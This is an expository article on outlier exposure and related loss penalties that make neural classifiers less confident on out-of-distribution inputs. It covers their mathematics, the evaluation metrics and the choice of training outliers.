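# Training penalties that make a model uncertain on unfamiliar inputs

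## What problem do these penalties address?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Neural classifiers give every class a probability, and users commonly treat the largest of these as the model's confidence. This can be badly misleading on inputs unlike anything in the training data, because a model may put nearly all its probability on one class when none of them applies. One group of remedies adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to favour widely spread probabilities on examples from outside the known classes. The best-known methods of this kind are outlier exposure (OE), which applies the term to an ordinary classifier, and prior networks, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities rather than a single set of them.

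Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the main task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that detect OOD inputs, defines a distribution as OOD when nearly all its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. In most tests, the OOD inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained to recognize, so a blurred photograph of a dog still counts as ID for a classifier with a dog class.

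### A digit classifier and a photograph

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified only 0.51% of the test digits. They then tested it on grayscale versions of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like aeroplanes, birds and trucks. The network labelled some of these photographs as digits with probabilities as high as 99.60%. The probability of its top choice averaged 49.2% over all the photographs, compared with the 10% it would have been if the network had spread probability evenly across the ten digits.

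Another digit classifier did worse on average. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that the classifier's mean top probability was 87% on black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures and 91% on random noise. Both networks read digits well, but their top probabilities on photographs differ by nearly forty percentage points.

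Ordinary training allows this kind of disagreement because the loss is an average over labelled examples from the training distribution. A photograph of a truck has no correct digit label and never enters that average, so two networks with the same outputs on every digit have the same loss, whatever they do with trucks. Their behaviour on trucks is a by-product of fitting the digits. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) similarly write in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that network behaviour is not well defined for inputs far from the training set. The usual justification for ignoring this gap is that test data will come from the same distribution as the training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. There is no guarantee that this assumption holds for deployed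 systems.

Hein and colleagues proved that a large class of common networks gives confident answers on inputs far enough from the training data. The output layer also contributes to this confidence, and explaining how requires a few definitions.

### Measuring how spread out a prediction is

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes first computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

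$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting list $p = (p_1,\dots,p_K)$ is the predictive distribution. Its entries always sum to one over the known classes, so softmax cannot return "none of these". The exponential also magnifies differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small additions to the logits can change the output greatly, so softmax rarely produces a uniform distribution on OOD inputs.

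Three quantities describe how far a prediction is from certainty or from some other distribution $q$:

- Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally likely.
- Cross-entropy, $H(q,p) = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, is the usual training loss for classifiers. When $q$ puts everything on the correct class $y$, it reduces to $-\log p_y$.
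- KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = H(q,p) - H(q)$, is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not symmetric: exchanging $q$ and $p$ generally changes its value.

The values below are for three classes, with the first logit increasing while the other two stay at zero. Here $u$ is the uniform distribution, and logarithms are natural.

| Logits | Predictive distribution | Entropy $H(p)$ | Cross-entropy $H(u,p)$ | KL from $u$ to $p$ | KL from $p$ to $u$ |
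|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.367 | 2.095 | 0.996 | 0.732 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.035 | 4.005 | 2.906 | 1.064 |

Here "KL from $u$ to $p$" means $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$. It keeps growing as the prediction becomes more confident, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ equals $\log K - H(p)$ and cannot exceed $\log K$, which is 1.099 here. If the input in the second row belongs to the first class, the task loss is only 0.095. If it belongs to the second, the loss is 3.095, and training strongly corrects the error. If it belongs to no class, ordinary training has no task loss to compute.

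### The common form of the penalty

The remedy is to supply the missing target. Besides the labelled ID data, the developer provides a set of training outliers, chooses the prediction the model ought to make on them, and charges the model for its distance from that choice:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[d\big(t,\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big]$$

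Here $\theta$ represents the model's parameters, $D_{\text{in}}$ the ID training data, and $D_{\text{out}}$ the training outliers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. In practice, each training step mixes ID data with outliers. Hein and colleagues, for example, filled half of every batch with outliers.

The formula leaves open the distance $d$, the target $t$ and the outliers $D_{\text{out}}$, and several groups made different choices in 2017 and 2018. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, minimised $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ and trained a generative network alongside the classifier to produce outliers near the edge of the ID data. Dhamija and colleagues used examples from additional classes as outliers and designed their losses to maximise entropy on unknown inputs and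 to separate known from unknown inputs by the magnitude of their internal features. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave OE its name and used cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, with large collections of real images and text as outliers. Hein and colleagues, who describe their work as concurrent with OE, penalised the logarithm of the largest class probability and made their outliers from noise. Malinin and Gales (2018) went beyond the formula with prior networks, which replace the predictive distribution with a distribution over such distributions.

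The general objective of Hendrycks and colleagues is also looser in that the penalty may compare an outlier with an ID example instead of a fixed target. This lets them apply the idea to models that estimate how probable an input is and have no classes. They list forerunners from 2016 and 2017, so no single paper can be credited with the idea. Neighbouring fields also had their own versions. Salehi and colleagues trace the use of outliers from other datasets under the names "outlier exposure" and "background modeling", note its similarity to semi-supervised anomaly detection, and observe that researchers in each field thought the idea was new.

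The penalty largely worked as intended on the digit classifier. Hein and colleagues trained a second network with blurred noise and scrambled digits as outliers, and its mean top probability on grayscale photographs was 10.5%, down from 49.2% and almost the lowest value possible with ten classes, even though it was trained on no photographs. On handwritten letters, the mean fell only from 82.1% to 78.7%. Some of the remaining confidence is reasonable, since a written "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. The same contrast recurs throughout this literature, where inputs that closely resemble the known classes are called near-OOD and inputs that differ strongly from them are called far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues class photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

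### Why this is not label smoothing

Two older techniques use almost the same mathematics for a different end. Label smoothing trains a classifier on softened labels, moving a little probability from the correct class to the others. The confidence penalty subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss:

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta\,H\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, borrowed the entropy term from reinforcement learning, where it keeps a system exploring, and compared the resulting confidence penalty with label smoothing on six benchmarks. They also showed that label smoothing with a uniform prior amounts to adding $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ to the task loss (their text describes an addition, but their printed equation has a minus sign), and that reversing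 the direction of the divergence gives the confidence penalty.

So the extra term in Lee and colleagues is the label-smoothing term, applied to other inputs. Pereyra and colleagues applied their terms to the task's own labelled examples, to improve accuracy on more data of the same kind. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, their network's error fell from 7.04% to 6.89% with label smoothing and to 6.77% with the confidence penalty. The two parts of the loss conflict on such examples, because one favours a probability of one for the label and the other favours an even spread, so the model learns something in between. Nothing in that loss treats an unfamiliar input differently from a familiar one. When the penalty is applied to outliers instead, there is no label for it to conflict with. A network that can tell the two sorts of input apart can therefore satisfy both terms at once, and Lee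 and colleagues credit the expressive power of deep networks for their penalty not reducing classification accuracy.

The distinction is easy to miss because authors use "confidence penalty" and "entropy regularisation" loosely. Readers can tell which kind of penalty a paper uses by checking which inputs enter the extra term.

### Scoring a detector

Most experiments on these penalties measure detection, which is whether a score computed from the model's output separates out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution (ID) ones. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the model assigns to its top class, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced as a baseline. A user picks a threshold, accepts inputs whose MSP is above it and flags the rest.

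The baseline works better than the raw probabilities suggest. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score (here, a lower MSP) than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an AUROC of 95% on black-and-white photographs, despite its mean confidence of 87% on them, because its confidence on real digits was usually higher. The baseline did worse with their part-of-speech tagger, which they trained on newspaper text and ran on weblogs, which are close to newswire in style. The tagger's mean confidence on the weblogs was 93%, and the AUROC was only 61%.

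AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can have a high AUROC and still give unreasonable probabilities. In the opening example, the digit network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 99.6% on grayscale photographs before they added any penalty. A threshold would have caught nearly all of the photographs. The penalty changed the network's stated confidence, which matters most to a user who reads the probability directly and has set no threshold.

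FPR95 is a detector's false positive rate at one strict setting, where its true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which group is called "positive", and authors disagree about this. In the 2018 OE paper, Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Hein and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to keep 95% of the ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID. Lee and colleagues use the same threshold as Hein's group but report the share of OOD inputs rejected, so higher is better.

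The two versions can give very different figures for the same detector. Suppose there are 100 ID and 100 OOD inputs. Ninety of the ID inputs have a higher MSP than every OOD input, and the other ten have a lower MSP than every OOD input. A threshold that flags 95 OOD inputs also flags those ten ID inputs, so FPR95 in the OE paper's sense is 10%. A threshold that keeps 95 ID inputs must be below the MSP of every OOD input, so FPR95 in the other sense is 100%.

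The name of a benchmark also doesn't show which version of FPR95 a paper used. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts ID inputs as positive. Its successor, by Zhang and colleagues, counts OOD inputs as positive, which, as written, matches the OE paper's convention. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark that takes its metrics from OpenOOD, labels OOD inputs positive but measures FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data is classified as ID. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports the same inconsistency across the wider literature, where studies cite one another but switch between the two calculations without explanation.

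In the OE paper's best-known result, Hendrycks and colleagues report that FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Both figures are shares of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged, so comparing them with a figure for outliers wrongly accepted would mix two different errors. AUROC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the positive and negative groups are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed. It is therefore safer to compare across papers, provided the test sets match.

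## What does a penalty towards the uniform distribution optimise?

Lee and colleagues called their penalty the confidence loss, Hendrycks and colleagues called theirs OE, and Dhamija and colleagues called theirs the entropic open-set loss. On a training outlier, the three are the same loss up to a constant. The confidence loss uses $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and $p$ is the prediction. The other two use the cross-entropy to uniform:

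$$H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k = \mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p) + \log K$$

The extra $\log K$ doesn't depend on the model, so with the same outliers and weight, all three produce identical updates. The methods differ in where they get their outliers and how they train. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, give the penalty a weight of 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and mostly fine-tune an already trained classifier.

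Direct entropy maximisation is a different loss. It adds $-H(p)=\sum_k p_k\log p_k$ on outliers, the same entropy term that Pereyra and colleagues applied to ordinary training data. Dhamija and colleagues describe their loss as maximising entropy, although they acknowledge that it is not identical to entropy. Both losses have their minimum at the uniform distribution, but the difference between them matters when a model starts far from that minimum.

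### Gradients on the logits

Gradient descent moves each logit $z_k$ against the derivative of the loss with respect to it (indirectly, by changing the network's weights). For the softmax function,

$$\frac{\partial \log p_j}{\partial z_k} = \delta_{jk} - p_k$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the classes and changing the sign gives the gradient of the cross-entropy to uniform:

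$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}H(u,p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_j(\delta_{jk}-p_k) = p_k-\frac{1}{K}$$

Each logit moves in proportion to how far its probability is from $1/K$. For negative entropy, the same rule and $\partial p_j/\partial z_k = p_j(\delta_{jk}-p_k)$ give

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\big(-H(p)\big) = \sum_j(\log p_j+1)\,p_j(\delta_{jk}-p_k) = p_k\big(\log p_k + H(p)\big)$$

When the model is nearly certain, $\log p_k$ for the top class and $H(p)$ are both close to zero, so the gradient on the top logit is too. The gradients on the other logits are also close to zero because each is multiplied by its class's probability $p_k$, which is tiny.

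The table gives the gradient on the top logit when there are three classes. The last column is for the penalty of Hein and colleagues, which is the logarithm of the largest probability and has gradient $1-p_1$.

| Logits | Top probability | Cross-entropy to uniform | Negative entropy | Log of top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.576 | 0.243 | 0.244 | 0.424 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.631 | 0.136 | 0.035 |
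| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 0.667 | 0.0009 | 0.00009 |

Near the uniform distribution, cross-entropy and negative entropy have almost the same gradient. But at logits of (4, 0, 0) the cross-entropy gradient is nearly five times larger, and at (10, 0, 0) more than 700 times larger. When one logit is $z$ and the rest are zero, the negative-entropy gradient on the top logit is $z\,p_1(1-p_1)$. With three classes, this gradient peaks at about 0.34, where the top probability is 0.77, and then decays roughly exponentially as $z$ grows.

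Under direct entropy maximisation, the outliers that most need correcting contribute the least to the update. This matters most in fine-tuning, because a trained classifier may already assign some outliers to one class with 99.99% probability. It matters less if training includes the outliers from the start, because the network may then never become so confident on them. The penalty of Hein and colleagues has an even smaller gradient at high confidence, yet it still brought their digit classifier close to uniform predictions on photographs. A vanishing gradient may even help when the outlier collection accidentally contains a few ID images, because the penalty then barely changes confident, correct predictions on them.

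### Losses that act on the size of the logits

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The gradients of cross-entropy and negative entropy therefore sum to zero over the classes, so they push the logits together without pushing their average up or down. That leaves the average free for other losses to use.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the free energy of the logits, a quantity borrowed from physics:

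$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Large logits give low energy. A developer can compute this score for any trained classifier, or fine-tune the classifier to widen the gap between ID inputs and outliers. The fine-tuning loss adds two squared hinge terms to the task loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

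with $m_{\text{in}}<m_{\text{out}}$. An ID input costs nothing once its energy is below $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier costs nothing once its energy is above $m_{\text{out}}$. The margins are in the units of a particular network's logits, so they don't transfer well. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant-disease images, therefore sets both from the energies of its own trained classifier on validation data.

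These terms don't require an uncertain prediction. The logits (4, 0, 0) and (−6, −10, −10) give the same probabilities, with 96.5% on the first class, but their energies are −4.04 and 5.96. If $m_{\text{out}}$ is 5, an outlier with the second set of logits has no penalty. While an outlier's energy is below the margin, the gradient on logit $k$ is $2(m_{\text{out}}-E)\,p_k$, which is largest for the top class, so confidence may well fall as a side effect.

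Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that the two parts of the energy objective can reach their optimum separately. At the optimum, the class probabilities are exactly those of an ordinary classifier, and only the energy indicates whether an input is an outlier. A user who reads only the stated probability can't count on this kind of training to warn them about outliers.

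The objectosphere loss, also from Dhamija and colleagues, keeps the uniform target and adds a condition on the feature vector $F(x)$, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\|F(x)\|,\,0)^2 & \text{for ID inputs}\\ \|F(x)\|^2 & \text{for training outliers}\end{cases}$$

Here $J_E$ is the entropic open-set loss, which is the ordinary task loss on ID inputs and $H(u,p)$ on outliers. The threshold $\xi$ sets a minimum length for ID features. If the last layer has no bias terms, a feature vector of zero makes all logits zero and the prediction uniform. Any other feature vector that gives every class the same logit also makes the prediction uniform. Dhamija and colleagues worried that a small step away from such a vector could quickly restore confidence, and the term $\|F(x)\|^2$ makes zero the only minimum for an outlier.

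They measured both quantities on a digit classifier trained with handwritten letters as outliers. The unknown inputs came from a dataset not used in training. The highest possible entropy with ten classes is 2.303.

| Training loss | Mean entropy, digits | Mean entropy, unknown | Mean feature length, digits | Mean feature length, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.015 | 0.318 | 94.9 | 32.3 |
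| Entropic open-set | 0.050 | 1.984 | 50.1 | 1.5 |
| Objectosphere | 0.056 | 2.031 | 76.8 | 2.2 |

Nearly all the change in entropy comes from the uniform target. That target also shrinks the features of unknown inputs almost to zero length, although it contains no term for length. The objectosphere term mainly makes the digits' features longer. This widens the gap between digits and unknown inputs for a detector that multiplies the softmax score by feature length, as Dhamija and colleagues suggest. The term also requires the developer to choose $\lambda$ and $\xi$.

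### The prediction that minimises the loss

Gradients describe the route that training takes. To find where it leads, suppose there is unlimited data and a model flexible enough to choose its prediction separately for every input. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID data and training outliers at $x$, $P(y\mid x)$ the true class probabilities for ID data, $f_y(x)$ the model's prediction and $w$ the penalty weight. The contribution of $x$ to the expected loss is

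$$-p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\log f_y(x) \;-\; w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\sum_y\frac{1}{K}\log f_y(x) \;=\; -\sum_y a_y\log f_y(x)$$

$$\text{where}\quad a_y = p_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(y\mid x)+\frac{w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}$$

The $a_y$ sum to $A = p_{\text{in}}(x)+w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Dividing by $A$ turns them into a probability distribution, and the contribution becomes $A$ times the cross-entropy from that distribution to $f$. Cross-entropy is smallest when its two arguments are equal, so the best prediction is $a_y/A$:

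$$f_y(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(y\mid x) + w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the same result by a longer route and write it as a mixture:

$$f_y(x) = s(x)\,P(y\mid x) + \frac{1-s(x)}{K}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

If ID inputs and outliers occur in the proportion 1 to $w$, then $s(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is an ID input. The model's prediction is a weighted average of the ordinary classifier's prediction, with weight $s(x)$, and the uniform distribution, with weight $1 - s(x)$. Replacing the uniform target with another distribution $q$ only changes $1/K$ to $q_y$.

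Take ten classes, a weight of 0.5 and an input for which an ordinary classifier would correctly give its top class 95%. If ID data are three times as dense there as outliers, the model's confidence is

$$\frac{3\times 0.95 + 0.5\times 0.1}{3+0.5} = \frac{2.90}{3.50}\approx 0.83$$

If outliers are nine times as dense, it is $(0.95 + 4.5\times 0.1)/(1+4.5)\approx 0.25$. Other ratios, and the weight of 1.0 that Hendrycks and colleagues used for text, give these values:

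| ID density to outlier density | Confidence, $w=0.5$ | Confidence, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 : 1 | 0.946 | 0.942 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.667 | 0.525 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.255 | 0.185 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

Doubling the weight has the same effect as doubling the density of the outliers. It makes the most difference where the two distributions overlap and very little where one dominates. Direct entropy maximisation has no equally simple formula, but solving it numerically for the two worked cases gives confidences of about 0.87 and 0.22 instead of 0.83 and 0.25. The two losses therefore have similar optima and differ mainly in how strongly they push a confident model towards them.

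The formula contains a ratio of densities but no measure of how familiar an input is. Suppose an input is extremely rare in the ID data and three times rarer among the outliers. Its ideal confidence is 0.83, the same as for a common input with the same ratio and class probabilities. The penalty lowers confidence on inputs that look more like the training outliers than like the ID data, and a very unfamiliar input may not look more like the outliers.

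Low confidence is also ambiguous, because it can come from uncertainty between classes or from a high density of outliers. In the ten-class example with $w=0.5$, an ordinary ID input that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes gets a top probability of 0.5. An input whose most likely class has a probability of 0.95 gets the same top probability if it lies where outliers are 2.25 times as dense as ID data.

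Bitterwolf and colleagues give an extreme case in which a classifier must identify the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. The national side differs by country, but the common side is the same everywhere, so the correct prediction for a photograph of the common side is a uniform distribution over all countries. If the training outliers are pictures of poker chips, the penalty trains the model to predict the same uniform distribution for them. A perfectly trained model then gives identical predictions for half of its legitimate inputs and all the outliers, even though coins and chips are easy to tell apart.

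### Inputs that neither distribution covers

Where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ are both zero, every $a_y$ is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Every prediction there has the same loss, so the network's architecture, starting weights and course of training determine what it predicts.

In a small experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a network to separate two clusters of points in a plane that extended from −50 to 50 in each direction. When they drew 100 outliers from the smaller square between −20 and 20, the network was confident only near the clusters and gave even probabilities across the rest of the plane, including the region outside the smaller square, which contained no training points. The loss did not directly constrain predictions there, but the network happened to extend the uniform prediction outwards, which is easier in two dimensions than in the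 thousands of dimensions of an image.

When they spread the same number of outliers over the whole plane, the confident regions stayed close to the clusters. The outlier density was now positive everywhere, so the ideal prediction was defined at every point, but there was only about one outlier for every 100 square units. The formula assumes unlimited data, so we can infer little from it about the gaps between actual examples.

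Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend outliers whose distribution covers every possible input, because the ideal score is then defined everywhere. They also show that coverage alone achieves very little. Uniform random noise formally covers every image, and they trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from such noise. It separated the two perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% on seven other test sets, slightly worse than guessing. Noise practically never produces anything resembling a photograph, so training didn't constrain the network's outputs on photographs of other things.

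A theoretical bound expresses the same dependence on the outliers. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider the model $\hat\theta$ that minimises the OE objective on a finite sample and ask how well it will do when the real outliers have a different distribution, $D_{\text{test}}$. Under certain assumptions, with high probability,

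$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat\theta)+w\,R_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta\big[R_{\text{in}}(\theta)+w\,R_{\text{out}}(\theta)\big] + w\,L\,W(D_{\text{test}},D_{\text{out}}) + \varepsilon$$

Each $R$ is an expected loss, either the task loss on ID data or the penalty on the real or training outliers. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that examples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. $L$ limits how quickly the penalty can change as an input changes, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the training sets grow. More data and a better fit reduce the other terms but do not change the distance term. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so a large distance removes the guarantee that a model will succeed but does not prove that it will fail.

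### The same quantities as a binary classifier

A much simpler method also estimates the ratio $s(x)$. It trains a network to distinguish ID data from training outliers, with $w$ setting the balance between the two groups. With unlimited data, the network's optimal output is $s(x)$. This led Bitterwolf and colleagues to ask what the uniform target adds to such a classifier.

Their comparison depends on when two scores count as equivalent. Since detection measures depend only on the order of the scores, two scores always perform identically if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. By this standard:

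- The energy loss is equivalent to the binary classifier. Its best energy is $m_{\text{out}}-s(x)(m_{\text{out}}-m_{\text{in}})$, which falls steadily as $s(x)$ rises.
- A classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers is equivalent if the score is one minus the probability of that class.
- OE with the MSP as its score is not equivalent. Its score is $s(x)\,[\max_y P(y\mid x)-1/K]+1/K$, which also depends on how sure an ordinary classifier would be about the class.

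If real outliers had the same distribution as the training outliers, $s(x)$ would be the best possible score, and OE's extra dependence on class information would only distort it. But real outliers usually have a different distribution, and class information then helps because an unfamiliar object that resembles the ID data overall may still not fit any single class well.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained all of these methods on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. The figures below are FPR95, the percentage of outliers wrongly accepted, so lower is better. The mean covers seven test sets not used in training, including CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other classes. In both rows with a binary classifier, the binary classifier shares its network with an ordinary classifier.

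| Method | What the score estimates | Mean | CIFAR-100 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | class confidence | 53.0 | 60.4 |
| Binary classifier | $s(x)$ | 19.6 | 77.5 |
| Energy loss | $s(x)$ | 18.6 | 65.6 |
| Background class | $s(x)$ | 18.8 | 72.0 |
| Binary classifier × class confidence | both | 16.0 | 58.8 |
| OE | both | 15.2 | 54.1 |

The means fall into two groups, much as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-100 (last column), all three methods that estimate $s(x)$ alone did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. This is probably because CIFAR-100 images look more like CIFAR-10 than like OpenImages, so the density ratio wrongly makes them seem more in-distribution. Adding class confidence recovers some of the lost performance, but even OE accepts more than half of these outliers.

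The advantage of the combined scores did not hold everywhere. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the binary classifier had a mean of 31.9% and OE 35.0%. Averaged over five combinations of datasets, the binary classifier had 18.9% and OE 19.5%, against 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that there is no clear best choice, but recommend multiplying $s(x)$ by the class confidence as the safest option when the situation is unknown. That product would also separate the coins from the poker chips, since it is close to zero for a chip and $1/K$ for the common side of a coin.

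These equivalences hold for ideal models, but in the experiments the training arrangement also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a binary classifier had a mean of 23.5% in its own network and 19.6% when it shared a network with the ordinary classifier. Sharing also improved the ordinary classifier as a detector, from 53.0% to 29.3%, although its outputs received no penalty. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the improvement in the ordinary classifier almost disappeared (67.6% against 67.2%).

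For detection, most of the gain seems to come from learning to tell ID data from outliers, which a developer can get without a uniform target. The uniform target makes that distinction show up in the class probabilities, which matters to a user who sees only those probabilities. However, it also causes the euro-coin problem, because the same number is then used for two purposes.

### Outliers as questions with no right answer

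The cross-entropy to the uniform distribution is a sensible training loss, but it was not derived as the probability of any observed event. This is an obstacle for Bayesian methods, which need such a probability (a likelihood) to update beliefs about a network's parameters. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) provides a likelihood by modelling how people build datasets.

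In their model, $S$ annotators label each image independently, and each of them chooses class $y$ with probability $p_y$. The image enters the dataset only if they all agree. Someone who has to label a picture of a radio as a cat or a dog can only guess, so the annotators will probably disagree, and the image is left with an undefined label. The probabilities of the two outcomes are

$$P(\text{all choose } y) = p_y^{S}, \qquad P(\text{undefined}) = 1-\sum_y p_y^{S}$$

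The probability of an undefined label is zero when one class has probability one and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Training treats each outlier as an image that the annotators rejected, so maximising the probability of rejection favours a uniform prediction. Wang and Aitchison also add a learned constant to the log-odds of an undefined label, so that the result depends less on how many outliers the developer includes.

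On this reading, the spread in the prediction is data uncertainty (which statisticians call aleatoric), or randomness in the answer that more examples would not remove. The annotator knows what a radio is, but none of the available labels fits it. The reading therefore applies only to inputs with no valid label. It gives no reason to lower confidence on a digit in an unusual style, which may be far from the training data and still have one correct answer.

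The new likelihood also pulls towards uniform much more weakly than OE does. With $S = 10$, the value Wang and Aitchison use, and without the learned constant, a ten-class prediction that puts half its probability on one class already makes an undefined label 99.9% likely, so spreading the probability further gains almost nothing. If the other nine classes share the rest equally, the cross-entropy to uniform is still 0.37 above its minimum. As the model becomes certain, however, the likelihood's gradient on the top logit approaches 1, whereas the gradient from direct entropy maximisation vanishes.

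In their experiments, Wang and Aitchison combined this likelihood with Bayesian averaging over many sets of network weights. This combination distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.3%, compared with 93.3% for OE and 90.4% for a Bayesian network trained without outliers. They did not test the new likelihood on these images in a single, non-Bayesian network, so we can't tell from the image results how much of the benefit came from the likelihood and how much from averaging.

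## Which outliers should the model be trained on?

Every loss in the previous section needs training outliers, but a deployed model will mostly meet different ones. The penalty is therefore useful only if low confidence carries over to outliers the model never saw. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by using different outliers for training and testing, and found that the effect can carry over surprisingly far. They trained a classifier of house numbers with web photographs as outliers and tested it on icons and emojis. At the threshold that catches 95% of the icons, the penalty cut the share of house numbers wrongly flagged from 11.4% to 0.3%. Some other choices of training outliers have almost no effect.

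### Diversity and quantity

The simplest source of outliers is an existing dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web, for classifiers of small images. For larger photographs they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia.

To find out which properties of an outlier collection matter, they varied the collection and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. Their tests had one OOD input for every five ID inputs, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

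A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 78.5% when trained on outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 classes, and 85.3% with 50. Adding more classes barely helped. In the paper's main experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers had an AUPR of 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that an outlier dataset's diversity matters, not just its size. The class counts alone are weak evidence for this, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so more classes also meant more images unless the team held the total fixed. Two of their other results separate diversity from size better. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images down to 50,000 examples made a negligible difference to detection. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but they come from only ten classes, and using them as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier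 hardly improved on the baseline.

Besides diversity, similarity between the two datasets may help explain the CIFAR-10 failure. CIFAR-10 contains trucks and CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, so some outliers closely resembled inputs that the classifier was supposed to recognize.

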